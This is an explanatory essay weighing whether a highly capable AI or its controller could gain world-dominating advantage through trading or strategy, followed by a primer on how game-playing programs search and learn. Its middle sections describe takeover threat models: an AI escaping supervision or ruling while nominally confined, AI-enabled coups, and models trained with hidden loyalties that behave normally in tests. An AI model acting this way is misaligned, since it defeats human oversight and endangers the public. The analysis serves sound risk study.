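# Could a highly capable AI system gain a decisive strategic advantage through finance or strategy?

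## The question and the steps of the argument

No human can now beat the best chess programs, but these programs have no power outside chess. They cannot buy a company or command soldiers, and whoever runs them can shut them down even when they are winning. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) nonetheless expect that a capable enough system could outmaneuver whole societies. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, expects, for example, that if AI speeds up AI research in a self-reinforcing loop, the resulting systems will be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her remark appears in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which describes the people who hold such views as a small world and many of their premises as hotly contested.

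The question is whether the kind of success machines have had in games and examinations leads to dominance over the world's markets, states and institutions. The winner might be an AI system itself or its controller, meaning the person, company or state whose instructions the system follows. Either would then hold what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. The kind of skill that wins at chess might lead to this advantage in two ways. A system could grow rich by trading better than everyone else, or it could out-plan its opponents directly.

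### The basic vocabulary

An AI system is software that does things people normally do by thinking, such as choosing a move in a game, translating a letter or finding a bug in a program. Programmers build most current systems by training them rather than writing them rule by rule. They set up a program with a very large number of adjustable values and run it on examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values to improve the output a little each time. The result is called a model.

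Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores instead of examples to copy. The system tries something and gets a score, and the training procedure makes whatever led to a high score more likely in future. A chess program can learn this way from nothing but wins and losses. But somebody has to supply the score. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Choosing an ally or a currency policy seems at least as bad a fit, since the result may take years to show and historians may still disagree about it.

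A narrow system can do only one kind of task; the standard example is a chess program. A general model is a single trained model that can do many kinds of task. The main examples today are large language models, which most people use as chatbots. General models sometimes compete with narrow systems at the tasks the narrow systems were built for. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, did better on a simulated two-armed robot than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. It also reports that the model improved on robotics tasks it was never explicitly trained for. Both claims come from Anthropic's own launch material, which thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

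An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and adjusting to the results, without a person approving each step. A model works as an agent if it is given the password to a brokerage account and told to make money, but not if it only drafts a letter to a stockbroker.

### Six steps from the chessboard to world domination

The argument needs all of the following, except that it can do without either the third and fourth steps or the fifth.

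1. Machines beat humans in bounded contests: tasks with fixed rules, a known set of moves and a clear score.
2. The competence carries over to open-ended work, where nobody has listed the moves.
3. In financial markets, that competence yields wealth with no ceiling that matters.
4. Wealth converts into control over people, firms and governments.
5. Better strategic reasoning defeats rivals, including rivals who have AI of their own.
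6. The lead lasts long enough to become irreversible.

Nobody seriously disputes step 1. It is evidence for the argument more than a part of it, because a system that had never played chess could still, in principle, run a trading firm or a foreign ministry very well. At games, machines passed the best humans and kept improving, so it would be odd to assume that human ability is a natural limit elsewhere.

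The argument depends far more on step 2, the move from bounded contests to open-ended work. Lee (2026) writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the usual tests consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. In a real workplace, tasks depend on one another and involve other people, the goal may change partway through, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether anyone did the job well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, makes a similar complaint about the best-known measure of AI progress, drawing on a list of shortcomings that METR itself published. METR's tasks were scored automatically and involved no other agents to compete or cooperate with. Few required careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalized mistakes. These gaps are a problem for the argument because a trader has limited capital, faces other traders and can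 go bankrupt on one bad position, and a government in a crisis is in a similar position.

Step 3 requires the AI's trading profits to keep growing as it trades larger sums, even though a large buyer pushes up the prices it pays and other traders are looking for the same opportunities. Those traders can also buy the same AI. When Fable 5.2 took first place on a widely cited index of model capability in November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* listed two trading firms, Jump Trading and Balyasny, among the model's named users. A developer could keep a better model for itself, and the finance route more or less requires that one does.

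Step 4, the conversion of wealth into control, is easy to overlook because rich people do have influence, even though a state can tax, freeze or seize their fortunes through the accounts and property registers it maintains. For the argument to work, an AI system would need a way to use money to gain control of the people who enforce the law before they react.

Step 5 depends as much on the opponents as on the system. A grandmaster who loses to a chess program is playing without one, but a state facing an AI-assisted rival very likely has its own AI system, perhaps a slightly worse one, as well as an army, territory and allies. Chess also can't show how much better a side must reason to overcome a weaker starting position, because both sides start with the same pieces.

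Step 6 is whether a company that is a year ahead can do something its rivals cannot undo before they catch up. Much depends on how long the takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it) takes, and on how quickly the leader's methods spread through leaks, sales or copying.

### Two routes, and what it takes to block them

Finance (steps 3 and 4) and strategy (step 5) are alternative routes to the same place, so a refutation of one leaves the other standing. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the probability that competence carries over to open-ended work. Given that it does, let *f* be the probability that the finance route works and *s* the probability that the strategy route works. Let *l* be the probability that the lead then lasts long enough. If the two routes are independent of each other, the probability of the whole is

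*c* × [1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)] × *l*

With values chosen only for illustration (*c* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1, *s* = 0.3 and *l* = 0.5), the result is a little over 9%. If an economist proved that no trader could ever earn enough, *f* would drop to zero, but the result would fall only to 7.5%. Halving *c* instead, on evidence that skill at scored tasks carries over badly, would bring it below 5%. Objections to carry-over or to the length of the lead therefore affect both routes, while an objection to trading profits, however good, affects only one.

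The independence assumption is too simple. A system able to outmanoeuvre governments would probably trade well too, so the two routes will tend to succeed or fail together, and having a second route adds less to the overall chance of success than the formula implies. But a fortune too small to buy control outright could still pay for the computers and staff that a strategist needs, so a partly successful finance route could raise *s*.

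### Three camps

People who disagree about the outcome often disagree about particular steps. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority and keep the system under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but expect humanity to lose control of it, with extinction or permanent subjugation as the likely result. Adherents of the replacement doctrine think AI will take over some or most human work but leave separate states and a recognisable economy in place. Dominance and extinction thinkers both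 accept that AI can bring a decisive advantage, but differ over who would hold it. Replacement thinkers believe that at least one of the six steps fails. Many of them reject step 2, because they doubt that present methods will lead to fully general AI.

The taxonomy is useful, but its four authors have a stake in the debate. They work for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts fit more than one category, and they call replacement the most varied of the three. That category includes Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who has put the risk of AI-caused extinction at zero, and some essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both predict dramatic progress within a few years.

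The advantages that the paper lists for the dominance camp do not include trading profits. That camp usually argues that automated AI research would lead to new weapons, cyberattacks, drone swarms and a surge in industrial production. Extinction thinkers give strategy a larger role. Their central argument is that a superintelligent system would plan and execute so much better than people that it could get around any attempt to contain it. So even a complete refutation of the finance route would change most of these thinkers' views very little.

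### AI at the end of 2026

The most striking recent result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two organisations of Lean specialists certified it the next day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it runs to about 17 million lines. By Alpöge's own account, he steered towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The task was far more open-ended than chess, since no one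 could have listed the moves in advance, but a checker could still give a clear verdict, as in a bounded contest.

AI models have improved quickly on software tasks, but the results look different where success is a matter of judgment. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. It rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although Lee points out that the confidence interval for the later figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and found that some abilities were still improving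 exponentially. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI is also speeding up its own development, though how much is disputed. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that scores on the company's internal capability index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check these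 findings. Two weeks later, OpenAI published fuller data and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones.

The models look weakest at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested six of them, including the two that lead its capability index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Data from inside the AI companies can make the models look strong or weak. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, instead estimates how long a task can be for agents to succeed 80% of the time: about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in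 the models' favour, and 9 minutes at Google.

The OpenAI figures are compatible, because a system can finish nearly half of its half-day tasks and still be reliable only on very short ones. Which figure matters more depends on the route to power. A trader who can cap the losses on each bet may do very well while being wrong half the time, but someone trying to overthrow a government probably gets only one attempt, so reliability matters more there.

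## What a decisive strategic advantage is and who could hold one

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", according to Grace's (2014) summary in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book. The definition does not mention AI, so the advantage could come from bombs or ships, and its holder could be a state, a company, a handful of people or a machine. One can therefore apply it to historical cases as well as imagined ones.

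### What the definition asks for

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is an ability that its holder may never use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, points out in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try for world domination, or might try and fail through bad luck. This makes the advantage hard to recognise from outside. An unused one leaves little trace, and a successful conquest does not prove that the conqueror had one beforehand, because weaker sides sometimes win by luck.

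Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on what everyone else has at the time. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A few regiments with machine guns could have beaten any army of that year but would lose to most armies now. A test score therefore can't show that an AI system has a decisive advantage, because it doesn't measure the AI, weapons and defences of the system's rivals. If many governments and companies each ran copies of one superhuman model, the copies together might outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because, as Grace notes, they would be working for different parties.

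Domination requires more than the ability to cause destruction. Sotala (2018) remarks in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear power's arsenal. But that person could not make the other nuclear powers pay taxes or hand over territory. The EA Forum entry suggests that a dominant power may also have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

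### Neighbouring and weaker ideas

A company that outsells its competitors has a market lead, and a company with no competitors has a monopoly. Both rely on the state's courts and police to enforce their contracts, so neither dominates the state. Hegemony is closer to a decisive strategic advantage. A hegemon sets the terms on which other states live, but those states keep their own rulers and soldiers and may break away when they see a chance. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* treats the Aztecs as a case of hegemony followed by defection. RAND's decisive economic advantage (2026) is a different idea, an early lead that economic feedback widens until a rival can no longer contest it.

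People often confuse a decisive strategic advantage with a singleton, an earlier concept of Bostrom's. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It need not be a tyranny, or even a government in the usual sense. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. Even a moral code could qualify if it spread until everyone found it in their interest to comply. A decisive strategic advantage is one way to get a singleton, since a front-runner could use its technology to stop others from catching up. But a singleton might also form by agreement among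 states, none of which could have imposed it, and the holder of a decisive advantage might decline to create one.

One objection is that the concept is stronger than an argument about risk needs. Suppose an AI launches an attack that kills most of humanity and destroys the AI too. It may not have had a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it never came to dominate anything, yet few outcomes are worse. Sotala therefore defines a *major strategic advantage* as enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. By catastrophic he means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. An AI would not have to be superhuman at everything to pose such a risk. Enough skill at one "crucial capability", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people, might be sufficient, and how much skill it would need depends on how good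 the world's defences are.

Sotala also doubts that AI systems would wait until they had a decisive advantage. If two systems could each take over the world given enough time to prepare, each has a reason to move first, even at poor odds. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The objection seems right about risk, since a low probability of world domination would not show that advanced AI is safe. The stronger concept of a decisive advantage is still useful, because ten million deaths would not by themselves put anyone in charge of the world.

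Kokotajlo moved away from the concept for a different reason. By the time he wrote his review, he was thinking more about *points of no return* than decisive advantages. An AI-induced point of no return is the moment when people who want to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their power to do so, which could happen years before any takeover. For example, companies might earn so much from AI systems they barely understood that no government could muster the support to slow development, even though nobody yet dominated anything. This date is more useful for estimating how much time is left to act. But influence usually declines gradually, so any single date is partly arbitrary. A society can also pass a point of no return without any person or system having gained the ability to rule it, so the idea is little help in identifying who could gain that ability.

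### Four hard cases

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, treats this as a decisive strategic advantage that America chose not to use. According to the post, America could have attacked the Soviet Union and won automatically, as the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to do in 1947.

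A few atomic bombs might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. One member of Grace's reading group pointed out that in 1941 and 1942 the Soviet Union had lost much of its army, a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans, and had recovered. It would probably have survived the loss of several cities, even if American bombers had got past its air defences, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another member doubted that the United States could have kept control of the world after winning it. With its nuclear monopoly, the United States could have done terrible damage, which is roughly what Sotala's weaker term describes, but it is much less clear that it could have ruled the world.

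The case also raises the question of whether a decisive advantage requires the willingness to use it. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, senior American officers were among those who argued for a preventive war early in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union still had no practical way to strike back. President Eisenhower balked at the number of dead: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Pimpale concludes that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly be a decisive advantage, and adds "plausible political will" to the definition. This makes sense when assessing a single owner. A germ that killed 99% of humanity might suit a terrorist group whose members were immune, but it would be useless to a democracy. Bostrom's definition works better for comparing possible holders, because an election or a coup can suddenly change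 an owner's willingness to use its weapons without changing the weapons themselves.

Britain at its industrial peak had a long technological lead over most of the world and the most populous empire up to that time. One reader of Kokotajlo's review argued that Western European powers, led by Britain, had almost achieved a decisive advantage. Britain did gain hegemony over a large part of the world, but it never ruled its main rivals, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, and it is hard to see how it could have. Kokotajlo argues that nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. He thinks a single company hoarding its ideas for a year or two would be harder to copy, although he came to see a serious flaw in his own argument about leads.

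The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century seem to give more support to the idea that a small force can take over something far larger. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) bases its argument on three of them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital the following year, with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and captured the city. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him and then through puppets, though the Spanish took another four decades to gain full control. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque carried out a Portuguese plan to dominate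 Indian Ocean trade by capturing strategic ports. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Better technology explains some of this, but Kokotajlo thinks it was not good enough to explain the rest. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on earlier conquests and their victims had never met anything like them. He argues that an AI might have a similar advantage in cunning and would not need miraculous weapons. It might advise one human faction in a war against others and end up effectively ruling the winners.

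Most of the criticism concerns disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his chosen heir, which led to a civil war, and by some estimates it killed between 60% and 90% of the population within a few years. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Critics such as Matthew Barnett argue that the difference is that Africans had immunity to the same diseases. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that concession after reading three long histories of the subject. He had predicted beforehand, in *predictions questions about conquistadors*, that guns would turn out to matter less than steel armour and horses, and that disease would turn out to have helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the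 number of native troops and starting the civil war.

His main reply is that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that even after losing 90% of their people, the Aztecs and Incas would still have greatly outnumbered the invaders. The critics answer that an empire that loses nine-tenths of its people, including most of its leaders, loses more than nine-tenths of its strength, because few people are left to give orders. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much organisation survives such a catastrophe, and the conquests alone don't provide enough evidence to settle that question.

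Another difficulty is that Spaniards made up only about 1% or less of the army that took the Aztec capital. Kokotajlo accepts this and says that an AI would also recruit human allies. But the argument then depends heavily on Spanish cunning, and much of the evidence for that comes from the Spaniards themselves. Gardiner observes that their letters and memoirs present the conquest as a just war and treat the native population as childlike. These writers had good reason to portray their enemies as easy to fool.

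None of the three men dominated the world, and Afonso held ports rather than empires. Cortés is the most interesting test of the definition because he did not have the means to defeat the Aztecs when he landed, and acquired in Mexico most of what he later used against them. So the resources an AI or a small group starts with are not enough to judge whether it could reach a decisive advantage. But Cortés's opponents had no warning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed to Grace's reading group, allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict against a completely unprepared world, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

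An AI-run fund that owned a tenth of the world's listed shares would be a major shareholder in nearly every large company and could probably choose some directors. But the owners of the other nine-tenths could outvote it, and it would command no soldiers or police, so it would fall far short of a decisive strategic advantage under Bostrom's definition. One participant in Grace's reading group imagined a hedge fund that secretly built a self-improving AI to rule the world. The participant expected the plan to collapse early, because other traders would notice the fund's success and investigators would follow before the AI had learned to influence politicians or prevent people from switching it off. This assumes trading skill arrives well before political skill, which might not be true of a general model. But even if the two arrived together, the AI would rely mainly on its political skill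 to gain power.

### An AI, its controller or a small group

An AI acting for itself would pursue goals that nobody gave it, or that its developers gave it by mistake. It would normally start under their supervision, with no money or legal standing. People might let it out, though in the usual story it escapes. Sotala lists several reasons they might do so: competitive pressure, confidence that it is safe, ethical or philosophical conviction, criminal or terrorist aims, or desperation, such as when someone is close to death. The AI might not need to leave. If it officially only advised a company but had never been wrong, managers might not want to risk their jobs by going against it. Sotala calls such a system "confined but effectively in control".

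A person or group might also gain a decisive strategic advantage by controlling an obedient AI. Such an AI has no goals of its own, so the controller supplies the goal and can also supply whatever the AI lacks, such as political judgement, a bank account or a seat in the cabinet. With that help, an AI that could never take over the world alone might be capable enough. The controlling group could be very small even if the project were huge, because, as Bostrom stresses in the chapter that Grace summarises, the group that builds a system and the group that controls it may be quite different in size.

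Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree about how small the controller could be. Christiano thinks a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A thousandfold jump would give it the output of a trillion-dollar organisation, which he reckoned would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He finds it much more plausible that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replies in his review that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He pictures a company using AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" to take over the US government rather than fight it, probably after the company's own AI systems have taken over the company.

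The likelihood that a decisive strategic advantage is used also depends on who holds it. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use one to form a singleton, partly because people are averse to risk. Another participant in Grace's reading group gave an example from the 1940s. The United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI with no aversion to risk might take it. The example covers only one possible kind of AI, and developers might well train theirs to be more cautious than a human general.

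### How a small group could take over a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people inside a company or government might use AI to seize power. Even dictators depend on other people. Generals need soldiers who will follow orders, presidents need officials, and both need a workforce to keep the economy running. If enough of these people refuse to cooperate, a coup fails. AI systems able to do the same jobs would remove that obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obeyed him personally, leaving fewer and fewer people whose refusal mattered.

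Hidden loyalties could have the same effect without anyone noticing. Someone with enough influence over training, such as a senior person at an AI company, might make a model secretly serve their interests while behaving normally in tests. The army and the civil service might then adopt the model in good faith. If the company also used the model to help build later ones, the model could pass its loyalty on to them.

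The third mechanism in the paper is exclusive access. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a leading company may progress so fast that its internal models are far better than any the public or the government has seen. A few executives could then have the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while those who might stop them had nothing comparable. Exclusive access would also help with the other two mechanisms, since it is easier to hide a loyalty in a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

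Constitutions, courts and legislatures already forbid coups, and a government could add rules for AI in particular. It could require military systems to obey the lawful chain of command rather than a named individual, have outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and buy from more than one company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards along these lines. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with AI assistance, claims that a decisive edge makes formal checks and balances practically irrelevant. That is nearly true by definition once somebody has the edge. Before then, plotters still need contracts, budgets and access to computers, and officials can deny them all of these if they enforce the law in time.

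Rival insiders are another obstacle. Other executives, engineers, generals and ministries would lose out if one faction won, and many of them would have their own AI. A plot inside an organisation therefore has to stay secret for longer than most secrets do. Pimpale gives the example of a drone swarm hidden by an AI company, which is valuable only while the state doesn't know about it. Rivals have a fair chance of catching the plotters if their models are nearly as good, but if the plotters' models are far enough ahead, rivals would be unable to tell what was going on.

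Developers could also train AI systems to refuse orders to help overthrow a lawful government, which would restore the obstacle that human soldiers and officials present today. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal or keep a private copy of the model without it. More awkwardly, both sides in a real constitutional crisis usually claim to be the lawful government, so a model that refuses one of them is deciding who should rule. Too much independence of this kind would start to turn an obedient AI into one that acts for itself.

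### How the six steps change with the holder

The record in games, step 1, is the same whoever holds the advantage. The other five steps become easier or harder.

| Step | AI acting for itself | Controller with an obedient AI | Small group inside a company or state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Carry-over to open-ended work | Needs almost every skill itself, including handling people | People can fill the gaps | People can fill the gaps, but AI must be able to replace soldiers and officials |
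| 3. Trading profits | Needs accounts and a human front first | Can trade openly | Can often skip this step and use the institution's money |
| 4. Turning wealth into control | Must pay or deceive people to act for it | A company needs this step; a state already has police and an army | Can skip it by capturing an institution that already has control |
| 5. Beating rivals | Faces its developers, governments and other AI systems | Faces other states and companies with AI | Faces its own colleagues first and other states afterwards |
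| 6. Lasting lead | Must outlast attempts to shut it down as well as competing systems | Must stay ahead of rival states or companies | A short lead over colleagues may be enough for a coup |

The small group appears to have the easiest route, but a coup would give it control of only one country. In most countries, even complete control of the government would not bring it close to world domination. A group that seized the United States or China would gain a leading AI industry and a nuclear arsenal, but would then have to repeat steps 5 and 6 against foreign governments that had just watched it take power.

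## How machines came to win at games

Since 1997 machines have beaten the best human players at one game after another. Deep Blue, the first chess program to beat a world champion in a match, searched huge numbers of positions and relied on human experts to tell it which ones were good. Later programs learned to judge positions for themselves, and then to play games with hidden cards, many players or negotiation. They didn't need much of what Deep Blue needed, but nearly all of them still depended on a few conditions that are present in games but missing from most of life.

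### Searching ahead in chess

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It lists its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own answers to those, and so on. These sequences form a game tree. The program can't follow every branch to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up things like captured pieces and king safety. It then works backwards from those scores, assuming each side picks its best move.

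The tree grows very fast. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking six moves ahead (three for each side) means scoring about 1.8 billion positions. Alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Suppose the program has found that one move leaves it in at least an even position. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that wins its queen for nothing. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because this reply already makes that move worse than the first. The program still makes the same final choice as it would after searching everything. If it always happens to examine the best moves first, it has to score only about 86,000 positions.

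IBM's Deep Blue ran this kind of search on 480 chips designed for chess, with an evaluation function that drew on chess books and grandmasters' advice. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat it 4–2 in 1996 and lost 3.5–2.5 to an improved version in 1997, according to HackerNoon. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the machine's speed in the second match at 200 million positions a second, compared with two for Kasparov. Deep Blue used speed to make up for poor choices about which positions to examine, and the close result suggests how well a strong human makes those choices.

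### Learned judgement in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. A typical position has a couple of hundred legal moves, and nobody had written a good evaluation function. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replaced the handwritten formula with neural networks, the trainable models described earlier. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes its program, AlphaGo, which used two of these networks. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, which the program used to focus its search on likely moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position. The policy network first learned to imitate human experts and then improved through self-play, in which a system plays against copies of itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015,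 and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described the following year, used no human games at all. It has a single network that produces both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. Its search grows the tree one position at a time. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest value of

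*Q* + *U*, where *U* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions the search has found beyond that move so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *P* is the probability the network gave the move before any searching, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term, *U*, is a bonus for exploring moves with a high *P* and a low *N*.

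Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1 and the search has tried move A nine times, with *Q* = 0.55 and *P* = 0.4. A's total is 0.55 + 0.04 = 0.59. The search has tried move B once, with *Q* = 0.50 and *P* = 0.3, so B's total is 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65. The next walk therefore goes through B, even though A has the higher *Q*. If B's *Q* stays at 0.50, its total falls to 0.60 after one more try and 0.575 after two, and the search returns to A. When a walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates *Q* for every move on the path. During training, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 such walks for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then favoured the moves it had tried most often.

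Self-play turns this search into a teacher. The search usually picks better moves than the network would pick without it, so the network can learn by copying the search. For each position in a finished game, the training procedure compares the network's move probabilities **p** with the search's preferences **π**, and its predicted result *v* with the actual result *z* (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss). It then adjusts the network to reduce

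(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's adjustable values from growing too large. The better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to copy. The opponent also improves at the same rate, so the program always has a well-matched sparring partner.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training.

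Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength still came from searching. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning. Without looking ahead, its network scored only 3,055, slightly less than the program that had beaten Fan Hui. The other roughly 2,100 points came from trying out moves on an exact copy of the game before making them, which a general or an investor can't do.

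DeepMind then applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program of the older kind, after four hours of training, during which 5,000 specialised chips generated practice games. It then beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the chess network cannot play Go well. The method carried over from one game to the next but the acquired skill did not, and people disagree about how much that shows about AI in general.

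### Hidden cards and regret

Unlike chess and Go players, who can see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards. The right way to play a hand therefore depends on how one would have played other hands. A player who bets only on strong cards gives them away, so a good strategy mixes in bluffs that opponents can't predict.

Regret matching is a simple way to find such mixtures. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains it with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. You play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose a dollar. Your regret for each action is what it would have earned you minus what you earned. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the regret for rock is 0. In the next round you choose at random in proportion to these regrets, playing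 rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

Now suppose you play scissors and your opponent plays rock. This round's regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. Adding them to the earlier ones gives totals of 1, 3 and 2, so your next mixture is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. An opponent who knew what you were doing could exploit these swings. But if both players use the method in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, their average mixtures over many rounds approach a Nash equilibrium, as Nebel and Mattmüller note in *Game Theory*. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each action a third of the time, and in the long run nobody can beat a player who does this.

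Counterfactual regret minimisation extends regret matching to games with many decisions. The program keeps separate regrets for each situation a player can tell apart, such as holding a pair of nines when the opponent has just raised. Since the player can't see the opponent's cards, the program averages over the hands the opponent might hold. It weights each hand by how likely chance and the opponent's strategy would be to lead to this situation, under the counterfactual assumption that the player was trying to reach it. The program then applies regret matching in each situation as it plays millions of hands against itself.

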